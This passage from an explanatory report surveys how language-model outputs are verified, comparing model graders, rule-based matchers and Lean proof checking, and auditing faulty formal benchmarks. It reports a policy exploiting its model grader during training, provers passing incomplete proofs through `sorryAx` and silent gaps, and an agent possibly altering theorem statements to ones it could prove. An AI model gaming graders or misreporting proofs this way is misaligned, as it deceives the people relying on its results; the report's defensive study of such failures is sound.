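| Math-Verify (rules) | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 61.0% |

Math-Verify scored 8.6% on short text, probably because it found nothing it could parse and the benchmark counted a missing verdict as an error. Rejecting correct answers alone couldn't produce a score that low, because half of the responses were wrong and a verifier that rejected everything would score 50%. On numbers, Math-Verify did as well as a small language model.

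Graders rely heavily on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it, 11 of 12 graders lost between 5.6 and 19 points, and Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Without a reference, the grader has to solve the problem itself. Even with one, graders often made mistakes on equations, questions with several correct options, and answers made up of several values. Some rejected the right values when they were in a different order.

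Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o did best, with 72.6%, but 709 of the responses were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. This suggests that a model's verdict on a disputed answer is only slightly more accurate than automatic rejection. On the numbers and expressions in this set, Math-Verify beat every language model tested. That result is weak evidence about ordinary outputs, because a strict matcher has an advantage when most responses are wrong and the set contains only cases on which models disagreed.

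A second benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers university-level and competition questions in four subjects. People labeled 3,989 responses, all written by the model QwQ-32B. Given the whole response, the most accurate grader specially trained for verification, xVerify-9B-C, was right on 96% of the chemistry responses but only 83% of the mathematics ones. Its overall accuracy was 91%. Qwen3-14B, a general model, matched that when it could write up to about 4,000 tokens before giving its verdict. With a limit of eight tokens, Qwen3-14B and several other models that reason before answering returned no valid verdicts.

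### Rules and model graders on the same problems

Chandak and colleagues found near-perfect agreement, but a model grader did much worse in Cai and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. On 500 MATH problems, the grader rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, which the paper reports as 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The paper's rule-based checker had rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on the same problems.

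Both percentages are shares of all 500 outputs. Cai and colleagues indicate this by calling them marginal rates, but Gupta and Joshi repeat them without that qualification. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepted, must be higher. At least 81 outputs were correct, so at most 419 were wrong. The grader accepted 168 of the wrong outputs, so the false positive rate was at least 40%. Similarly, at most 332 outputs were correct, so the false negative rate, the share of correct outputs that the grader rejected, was at least 24%.

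The actual error rates were probably even higher. The outputs came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any further training, and Cai and colleagues report elsewhere that this model scores 52% on the same problems. If the rule-based checker accepted about 260 of the 500 outputs, adding its 52 false negatives gives about 312 correct outputs and 188 wrong ones. The model grader would then have accepted about 89% of the wrong outputs and rejected about 26% of the correct ones, while the rule-based checker would have rejected about 17% of the correct ones. These rates are estimates because the 52% is an average over several samples, not a count for these 500 outputs.

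Cai and colleagues do not name the grader behind these counts. In their experiments they use TinyV, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, and small graders can be much worse, as Yan and colleagues' table shows. An untrained base model also produces many malformed outputs, and some graders accept empty or meaningless responses. A paper that reports grading by a language model may therefore have used a verifier almost as good as a person or one that approves most wrong answers.

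*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based matchers with model graders on outputs for problems from four mathematical training collections. GPT-4o labelled the outputs as correct or incorrect, and two people who checked 1,000 of its labels agreed with them closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Gupta and Joshi took their figures for rule-based matchers from this study, which found that nearly everything the matchers accepted was correct, but that they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average and as many as 22% on the hardest collection. The matchers also rejected a larger share of the correct answers written by stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge.

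### Adding a model to the rules

Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which, as with TinyV, a model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. They used a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with no training in verification. About a third of the answers this model accepted were wrong, but these were few compared with the answers the rules had already accepted, so more than 98% of everything the hybrid accepted was still correct. The hybrid also recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone.

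A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 when trained with the hybrid verifier instead. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. Both post-training scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates them somewhat.

Huang and colleagues trained the same small model to verify answers, which made it a more accurate grader but gave a worse result when used to train a policy. Among the outputs that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a smaller share of the outputs it accepted were wrong. From about step 450 of training, however, the policy learned to exploit the grader. The rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell, and the policy's best benchmark average was 55.6, barely above the average from training with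 the rules. Accuracy on a fixed set of outputs does not measure this weakness, because the policy goes on to produce outputs outside that set.

Whether a grader writes out its reasoning may matter. xVerify, which gives only a verdict, did not show the same problem. When Huang and colleagues used its 3-billion-parameter version in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They recommend graders of this kind where rule-based checking is not enough. However, the evidence is a single successful run with one policy, and training a stronger policy might expose weaknesses that this run did not.

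Cai and colleagues had less success when they sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV and rewarded the ones it accepted. Three of the four models they trained did worse on average than with the rules alone, and the fourth did slightly better. The largest model averaged 39.3, against 41.1 with the rules alone. Correct answers that the rules reject are rewarded only occasionally with this method, which may explain the difference from Huang and colleagues, whose grader reviewed every rejection. All four models did better than with the rules alone once Cai and colleagues also used TinyV's verdicts to correct the training updates for the estimated rate of false negatives. Every model did worse with a model grader's verdict as the only reward than with the rules, and the largest scored more than 11 points lower.

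Anyone who trains against a model grader therefore needs a separate check on it. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems, compared the grader's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts, and saw the two diverge. The second grader should not make the same errors as the first. Adding more models does little to ensure this, so people should grade part of the sample. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

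## Checking a formal proof, and why most outputs never get one

The kernel of a proof assistant checks a formal proof by fixed rules and gives the same result for the same proof every time. It needs neither an answer key nor a language model as grader. However, someone first has to state the claim formally and find a proof, and nobody does this for most language model outputs.

### From a claim to a checked theorem

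Euler's formula *n*² + *n* + 41, which first fails at *n* = 40, also fails at 41, 82, 123 and every later multiple of 41, because 41 then divides all three terms. This Lean theorem states and proves the divisibility:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem euler_divisible (k : ℕ) :
    41 ∣ (41 * k) ^ 2 + 41 * k + 41 := by
  use 41 * k ^ 2 + k + 1
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematical definitions and theorems. The word `theorem` introduces a name for the result, and `(k : ℕ)` makes *k* an arbitrary natural number, counting from 0. The statement is between the next colon and `:=`, and the proof follows `:=`. The symbol `∣` means "divides". `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are commands that build a proof. To prove that 41 divides a number, it is enough to give the quotient, which `use` supplies. That leaves the equation (41*k*)² + 41*k* + 41 = 41(41*k*²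 + *k* + 1), which `ring` proves by ordinary algebra.

A claim goes through five steps to become a checked theorem:

1. Formalise the claim. A person or a model writes the statement. When a model does this, researchers call it autoformalisation.
2. Search for a proof. Here the search has to come up with the quotient.
3. Compile the file. Lean looks up every name and runs the tactics, which produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language. A misspelt lemma or a tactic that gets stuck causes an error here.
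4. Check the proof. The kernel goes through the proof that the tactics produced. If a bug in `ring` led to an invalid step, the kernel would reject it, so nobody has to trust the tactics.
5. Inspect the axioms. The command `#print axioms euler_divisible` lists every axiom on which the theorem depends.

The last step matters because Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. The file still compiles, with a warning, and the kernel accepts the theorem, which then depends on an extra axiom called `sorryAx` that can prove anything. A finished proof should depend on at most Lean's three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another makes equivalent objects equal when a new type is built from them, and the third is the axiom of choice. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses this list to reject any proof with a placeholder or an added axiom.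 It also rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result without a kernel check.

### What the kernel certifies

When the kernel accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms by Lean's rules, given the statement's definitions. The theorem above therefore holds for every natural number *k*, which no finite test suite could establish. This assumes that the axioms are consistent and that the kernel has no bug that makes it accept a false proof. Independent programs can recheck the proof to guard against such a bug. According to Lean's website, a public benchmark of these programs, the Lean Kernel Arena, went live in 2026.

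The guarantee covers only the exact statement. `euler_divisible` shows that 41 divides the value of Euler's formula at every multiple of 41, but not that the value is always composite. For *k* = 0 the value is 41 itself, which is prime. A theorem for the stronger claim would have to require *k* > 0 and state that the value is not prime.

Jana and colleagues list four requirements for translating a written theorem and its proof into Lean. The kernel must accept the file, the proof must contain no placeholders, the formal statement must have the same meaning as the original, and the formal proof must follow the original argument. Lean can check the first two. Checking the other two requires comparing formal text with ordinary prose, so a human or a model has to judge them.

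### Why a failed search settles nothing

If the kernel rejects a proof, that attempt does not prove the statement, but another one might. The underlying idea may even be right, for example if the only error is a lemma name that Mathlib has since changed. Even a thousand rejected proofs do not show that the statement is false.

In principle, a program could generate every possible proof in order of length and pass each one to the kernel. It would eventually find a proof of the statement if one exists. Otherwise it would run forever, and an observer would never learn whether a slightly longer proof might work. Logicians call provability semi-decidable because this procedure can confirm every provable statement, but no procedure can also identify every unprovable one.

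No program can decide, for every statement, whether Lean can prove it. If one could, it could also decide whether any program *M* eventually stops, by checking whether Lean can prove the statement "program *M* stops". If *M* stops, a record of its run gives a proof. If *M* never stops, the statement is false and has no proof, assuming that Lean's axioms prove no false statement of this kind. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

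A second search, for a proof of the negation, often helps. If it succeeds, the original statement has no proof unless the axioms are inconsistent, so the first search can stop. The second search also exposes some faulty formalisations. For example, if the theorem about prime-generating polynomials is missing the word "non-constant", the second search can disprove it by using the constant polynomial 7 as a counterexample.

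Refutations are also common in research. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 of these families as counterexamples to general statements. A system that only tried to prove the statements it received would have missed them.

A search for a proof and a search for a refutation can both run forever, because some statements are independent of the axioms, meaning that neither they nor their negations have a proof. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger but do not settle it either.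 Turing's result implies that independent statements exist, because if every statement had a proof or a refutation, running both searches would always give an answer.

In practice, a search ends when the time or money runs out, and the right result is then no verdict, not a rejection.

### Claims with no formal counterpart

An output may lack a formal proof because its claim has no formal counterpart, because the library lacks the definitions needed to state it, or because the prover doesn't find a proof within its computing budget. More computing power mainly helps with the last of these.

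Much of what people ask of language models has no formal counterpart. No axioms determine whether a summary is fair, whether a medicine is safe or how long the Nile is. A physicist can formalise a problem by adding the relevant laws as assumptions, and the kernel can then check that the answer follows from them. Measurements are still needed to determine whether those laws apply to a particular bridge or circuit.

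Even within mathematics, no formal proof can show that a Lean statement means the same as a paragraph in a textbook, because the paragraph has no exact formal meaning to compare. If somebody has already written a trusted formal version, a program can try to prove that the two formal statements imply each other. Jana and colleagues do this during training, but new mathematics usually has no trusted version.

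### Missing definitions and wrong statements

Mathlib holds hundreds of thousands of theorems, but research papers often use concepts that nobody has added to it. Defining them can take longer than writing an ordinary proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians formalised a recent result by Peter Scholze. A team of experts needed a month just to state its key intermediate theorem in Lean.

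In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), adding a library of formalised physics to the prompt helped the open model Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solve more of LeanPhysBench, a collection of physics problems in Lean. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 10% of the problems without the library and 15% with it.

A model can also write missing definitions itself, but a mistake in one changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it. The file may still compile. Jana and colleagues report that on ShadowBench, a benchmark of 178 research-level examples, the best agent produced statements that compiled in 61.8% of cases, but only 11.2% had the intended meaning.

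The paper's own benchmark contains 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Of these, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. Each system received a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and had four attempts to translate both into Lean. Two language models then judged whether the Lean statement had the right meaning.

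| System | Compiles | Right statement and full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, single response | 89.4% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, single response | 63.7% | 25.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, in which a model edits a file, runs Lean, reads the errors and tries again. Numina-Lean-Agent and AIProver add tools and instructions designed for Lean, and AIProver also includes a model trained for the task. Results differ widely between rows with the same underlying model, so a single "autoformalisation success rate" means little without a description of the rest of the system.

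For Claude Code with Opus 5, the success rate stays at 41.9% even if unfinished proofs count. When the agent wrote the right statement, it nearly always proved it, so most failures were errors in translation. However, the systems received a written proof to follow, and an agent that couldn't prove the right statement may have changed it to one it could prove.

The rates for ordinary research papers may be lower. A language model wrote the prose versions of the 700 Mizar theorems from the formal originals, and it probably spelled out more than a mathematician would. The judges can also make mistakes, and the comparison comes from AIProver's own developers. But both underlying models now have successors, which may do better.

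With enough effort, an AI system can formalise even very long proofs. Jana and colleagues report that Claude took eleven days and six billion output tokens to formalise the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians supplied the target statements and stayed involved. An expert review found that the model was good at repairing individual proofs but poor at choosing definitions and fitting the parts together, which is work that a kernel cannot check.

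### Searching for a proof within a budget

Once the statement is ready, the prover has a limited number of attempts. In whole-proof sampling, a model writes complete proofs independently of one another and the developer compiles each. Vamshi and Yang compared this with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more attempts on the plans that have done well so far. The tree starts from the theorem, and each branch is a plan for proving it, written in ordinary language. The search repeats four steps:

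1. Select a branch. Starting from the theorem, the program moves to the branch with the largest value of *Q* + √2 × √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*), where *Q* is the branch's average reward, *N* is the number of visits to it and *N*ₚ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that have had few visits.
2. Propose subgoals. A model suggests four possible next steps in the plan.
3. Score them. A critic, also a language model, gives each subgoal five scores from 0 to 100, and the program averages and rescales them to between 0 and 1. A generator then writes several complete Lean proofs that follow the plan, and the program adds the share that compile.
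4. Update the tree. The program adds this reward to the totals for every branch along the path.

If the critic's average is 0.7 and one of two proofs compiles, the reward is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If neither compiles, the subgoal still gets 0.7, so the reward can guide the search before it finds any proof. The compiler's error messages never enter a prompt. With four rounds, four subgoals per round and two proofs per subgoal, the generator makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 attempts.

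The critic affects only how proof attempts are allocated. A poor critic wastes some attempts but cannot make an invalid proof pass, whereas a model grader whose verdict is the reward can mistakenly reward one.

Vamshi and Yang tested the method on MiniF2F, a collection of school competition problems up to olympiad level, and PutnamBench, which draws on a North American university competition. These are the results for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which did all three jobs:

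| Benchmark and attempts per problem | Whole-proof sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F, 32 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| MiniF2F, 256 | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| PutnamBench, 32 | 18 of 659 | 26 of 659 |
| PutnamBench, 128 | 22 of 659 | 36 of 659 |

On MiniF2F, making eight times as many attempts raised whole-proof sampling's score by only 2.3 points. Tree search with 32 attempts came within half a point of sampling with 256 attempts. It also used about a third fewer tokens than sampling with the same number of attempts, because the generator wrote shorter outputs. The PutnamBench counts come from a single run of each method, so chance could explain part of the gap between 18 and 26.

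The compiler's verdicts were important to the search. When the reward came from the critic alone, the search scored 81.6% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly below whole-proof sampling. Vamshi and Yang also checked the axioms behind every proof that compiled. All of Goedel-Prover's proofs passed, but some of another prover's depended on `sorryAx`, so they didn't count.

### Credit for unfinished proofs

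A compiler gives a proof that fails at its last step the same zero as nonsense. This contributes to sparse rewards on hard problems, so some researchers want a learned model that scores proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing models could do this, using 250 pairs that each contain a correct Lean proof and a faulty one for the same problem. The faulty proofs contain small changes, typical prover errors, misleading comments, long but flawed arguments, or Python code in place of Lean.

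A model gets a pair right only if it picks the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, scored 59.8%. The best specialised prover scored 24.4%, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B scored 0.4%. A model that always chose the first proof would score zero, so a model that scores near zero is probably doing that, or giving unusable answers, more than it is preferring wrong proofs.

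These scores are a poor guide to which model makes a good critic. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored only 9.4% in Ulusan and colleagues' test, but when Vamshi and Yang replaced Goedel-Prover with it as the critic, their result on MiniF2F with 32 attempts rose from 84.2% to 86.1%. Their critic judged plans in ordinary language, which may be easier than finding an error in Lean code.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can identify which of two failed proofs is closer to working, which is what matters most for partial credit. Each pair contains a correct proof and a faulty one, which Lean can already tell apart.

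Jana and colleagues give partial credit without a learned model. During training, a file that does not compile receives a reward of 0.05. If it compiles but the proof has gaps, it receives between 0.15 and 0.50, depending on whether Lean can prove its statement equivalent to a reference version. A complete proof of the wrong statement receives 0.30, less than an unfinished proof of the right one. This rewards the policy for stating the theorem correctly. The reward doesn't measure progress on the proof, since an attempt with one small gap gets the same credit as one that uses `sorry` in place of the whole proof.

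### What stronger provers can do

The provers that Vamshi and Yang tested have only seven or eight billion parameters. Tan reported in May 2026 that a much stronger system, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench. If it used the same 659 problems, it proved about 580 of them. In that case, Goedel-Prover's tree search, which failed on 633 problems with 32 attempts, missed existing proofs for at least roughly 550 of them.

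Such differences come partly from the budget, meaning how many proofs a model may try. According to Tan, an earlier Goedel-Prover could try up to 25,600 proofs for its hardest problems, 800 times a budget of 32.

Research theorems are harder than competition problems, whose solutions a student can write in an hour or so. Jana and colleagues report that no model proves more than 20% of ArXivLean, a set of 41 theorems from recent research. Other systems with larger budgets may do better, since OpenAI had formal proofs of new results by August 2026.

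OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of its model Astra, in fields such as coding theory and group theory. The model first found arguments in ordinary language, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no `sorry` and took this to mean that every step was verified, but a proof without `sorry` can still depend on an unwanted axiom. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes, a machine can re-check each proof, so readers can inspect the axioms themselves.

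### The manuscripts without a Lean proof

OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 shows how often even a leading developer publishes mathematics without a formal proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that "many of the proofs" had been formalised and promised to add more, but gave no number. Two days later, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) found that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, had a Lean proof of their main result.

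On 9 October, Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gave a higher figure from OpenAI of 300 main results formalised out of 719 manuscripts (about 42%). Leech and colleagues also gave 42% the next day. OpenAI may have formalised more results since the lower count, or the lower and higher counts may use different criteria. On the higher count, 419 manuscripts (58%) still had no formal proof of their main result.

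The total had fallen from 722 to 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected proofs and clarified assumptions in 14 other papers. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that the unformalised results might have problems and promised quick corrections.

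Three withdrawals in the first days are little evidence of how many other manuscripts contain serious errors, because mathematicians had barely begun to read them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. The kernel has not checked the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof, though their results may still be correct.

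The manuscripts with a Lean proof are better supported, but Leech and colleagues report that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in those proofs matched the original problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. The 372 families correspond to roughly 9% of the problems, and the other 91% may include some lesser successes as well as failures.

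## When a checked proof does not answer the question

A proof can pass Lean's kernel without answering the original question. The formal statement may differ from the question, the software around the kernel may report an unfinished proof as complete, or the model may supply an "answer" that only restates the problem. Published benchmarks and results include examples of all three.

### Subtraction, division and the wrong kind of number

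Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. No natural number equals 2 − 3, so Lean's subtraction of natural numbers returns 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative. As a result, (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, not 2. Division by zero also returns 0. Lean therefore accepts these results:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℚ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
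example : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The word `example` introduces an unnamed result, ℚ is the type of rational numbers, and `norm_num` is a tactic that does arithmetic. The last line is the claim that some rational number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0. In ordinary arithmetic no number does, but in Lean *x* = 0 works.

These conventions cause no trouble if the statement excludes the inputs where they differ from ordinary arithmetic, for example by requiring that *x* is not zero. Translators often forget to do this. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements. Let *M* be the set of all numbers *a*² + 1 and *N* the set of all numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. The task is to show that *N* contains all of *M* and something more. The Lean version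 uses natural numbers, so *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 when it should be negative:

| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5, ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5, Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

*M* contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, *N* contains these numbers and also 1, so the claim is true. In Lean, *N* is missing both 1 and 2, so *M* is the larger set and the claim is false.

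Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which can also change an answer. The smallest integer *n* for which 1/2 < *n*/9 is 5. With rounding, 1/2 is 0 and *n*/9 stays at 0 until *n* = 9, so the answer to the formal version is 9.

### Missing conditions and dropped parts

Dropping a condition from a theorem's conclusion usually makes the theorem easier to prove. One textbook exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. A Sylow *p*-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of *p*. The Lean version did not require *p* to be prime or to divide 312. A prover could therefore choose *p* = 1, for which the subgroup has a single element and is always normal.

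A missing hypothesis makes a problem harder, or even impossible, because the theorem then has to hold in more cases. A problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad takes 997 points in a plane, marks the midpoint of every pair and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false. Only omissions from the conclusion make a problem easier, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically do.

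A formal theorem that omits a hypothesis can still be true. The same paper's first example is an exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space *V*. The task is to find a subspace that meets the map's null space only at zero and has the same image as *V*. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which the paper says the result needs, but the theorem is still true, and more general than the exercise. Given the axiom of choice, which Lean assumes, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space has both required properties.

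Translators also drop whole parts of a question. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality and determine when its two sides are equal, but several versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain only the inequality. In a 1981 problem, the solver must find the value of *f*(4, 1981) for a given function *f*, but the Lean version requires a proof of a rule that gives each value of *f*(4, *y*) from the one before.

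A more accurate translation does not help if the source is wrong. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. Substituting *y* = *u* + 2*x* turns the equation into *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, so the correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*.

### Contradictory assumptions

Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so if a theorem's hypotheses contradict one another, a prover can prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous because it is true but applies to no actual object.

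One extra case can make a formal hypothesis contradictory, so that any conclusion can be proved from it. One FormalMath problem takes a sequence in which, for every positive integer *n*, the terms *a*_*d* for all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2^*n*. The task is to prove that *n* divides *a*_*n*. The Lean hypothesis also covers *n* = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, and a prover could just as easily show that *n* never divides *a*_*n*.

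One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, had a similar fault. It involves the smallest period of an infinite repeating word, and the Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 is always a period in Lean, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no positive period could meet the requirement. The developers have since corrected the statement.

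Other contradictions are much harder to see. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe one from their translation of a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The source lists certain zeros of a function by absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by real part. A list ordered by real part cannot exist, because some of these zeros have arbitrarily small positive real parts, so none can come first. The proof compiled, and every language model judge in their comparison accepted the statement.

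### What an audit of five benchmarks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for typical faults, and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several of these exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 collections with 10,318 entries. It produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 had machine-checkable evidence of a fault. Half of those 398 were axioms in ProverBench's files that a prover could cite instead of giving a proof. Another 79 were counterexamples to the statements.

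One statement can produce several findings, so the audit's 4,833 findings in 10,318 statements do not mean that 47% of the statements are faulty. ProverBench, for example, has 370 findings for only 325 problems. The audit also counted seven versions of miniF2F separately, although two of them contain the same statements. Most findings are only warnings, such as that the program could not prove that a divisor is never zero. In a manual check of 55 such warnings, 42 were judged to be real problems.

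The number of certified faults does not give an error rate either, because a program cannot check whether a statement has the intended meaning. In ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, the audit certified only five faults in the original statements. Another audit, *Ground False*, whose labels Mei and Douglas used, labeled 204 of 367 ProofNet statements unfaithful. The two audits may have used slightly different releases of ProofNet, but that probably explains little of the gap.

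Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 unprovable statements with certified faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Many of the faulty statements in ProofNet were too easy, and the provers the team tested scored lower on a corrected version.

The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose that 10 of 100 statements are impossible to prove, 10 are trivial, and a prover can solve half of all correctly stated problems. It solves 40 of the 80 correctly stated problems and all 10 trivial ones, for a score of 50%. If the 20 faulty statements were corrected, it would still score about 50%, even though a fifth of the original benchmark did not test the prover's ability.

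Scores on miniF2F also depend on the version. The number of certified faults ranges from 0 to 13 across the seven versions, and papers often omit the version.

### Proofs that compiled with a gap

Even when the statement is right, a proof can compile without being complete. Lean normally warns when a proof contains the placeholder `sorry`, but in versions before 4.20.0 a bug allowed one tactic to leave a gap without a warning. Searching the proof's text for `sorry` doesn't reveal the gap, because the word isn't there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such gaps in at least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had reported as successes.

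The proofs that Vamshi and Yang rejected for depending on `sorryAx` all came from one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. These are its counts on PutnamBench:

| Method and attempts per problem | Compiled | Passed the axiom audit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit changed the ranking of the provers. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover appeared to solve 44 problems, compared with 36 for Goedel-Prover, but only 25 of the 44 solutions were real. With whole-proof sampling, making four times as many attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but the real gain was one. Each count comes from a single run, so the exact numbers could differ if the runs were repeated.

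Ammanamanchi and colleagues argue that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The audit only partly supports this, since it removed no proofs by the other two provers. But nobody can know in advance which prover will have the problem, and listing the axioms takes one extra command.

### Compiled calculations and other kernels

Some proofs reduce to a long calculation. Lean's kernel can check that Euler's formula gives 39 primes in a row, but it is too slow for a calculation with billions of steps. The tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code instead and adds an axiom that the result is correct. Anyone who accepts the proof then has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known bugs in the compiler have led to proofs of `False`, from which any statement can be proved.

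An audit for these axioms should check that a proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, because that test rejects `native_decide` in every version. According to Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation of an online proof checker, Lean's developers reworked the axioms behind `native_decide` in version 4.29, so a list of forbidden names written for earlier versions could miss the new ones.

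Compiling a Lean file can also run code in it. Axiom Math warns that its checker trusts the Lean environment, so a sufficiently creative adversary could make an invalid proof appear valid. For untrusted code, it recommends slower tools that check proofs in isolation. Code from a model trained with rewards for accepted proofs should count as untrusted, even if nobody intends harm.

Comparator is one tool for this purpose. According to its page in Lean's package index, Reservoir's *Comparator*, it requires a sandbox, which limits what the submitted code can reach, and a program that exports finished proofs to a file. It can also check the proofs with a second kernel, nanoda. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which documents software for marking students' proofs, explains that comparator rebuilds the submission in the sandbox, exports the result and replays it through the kernel. The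 verdict therefore does not depend on what the first Lean process reported.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator would not address the bug that left silent gaps. But it also checks axioms, so it should at least reject the proofs that Vamshi and Yang removed because they depended on `sorryAx`.

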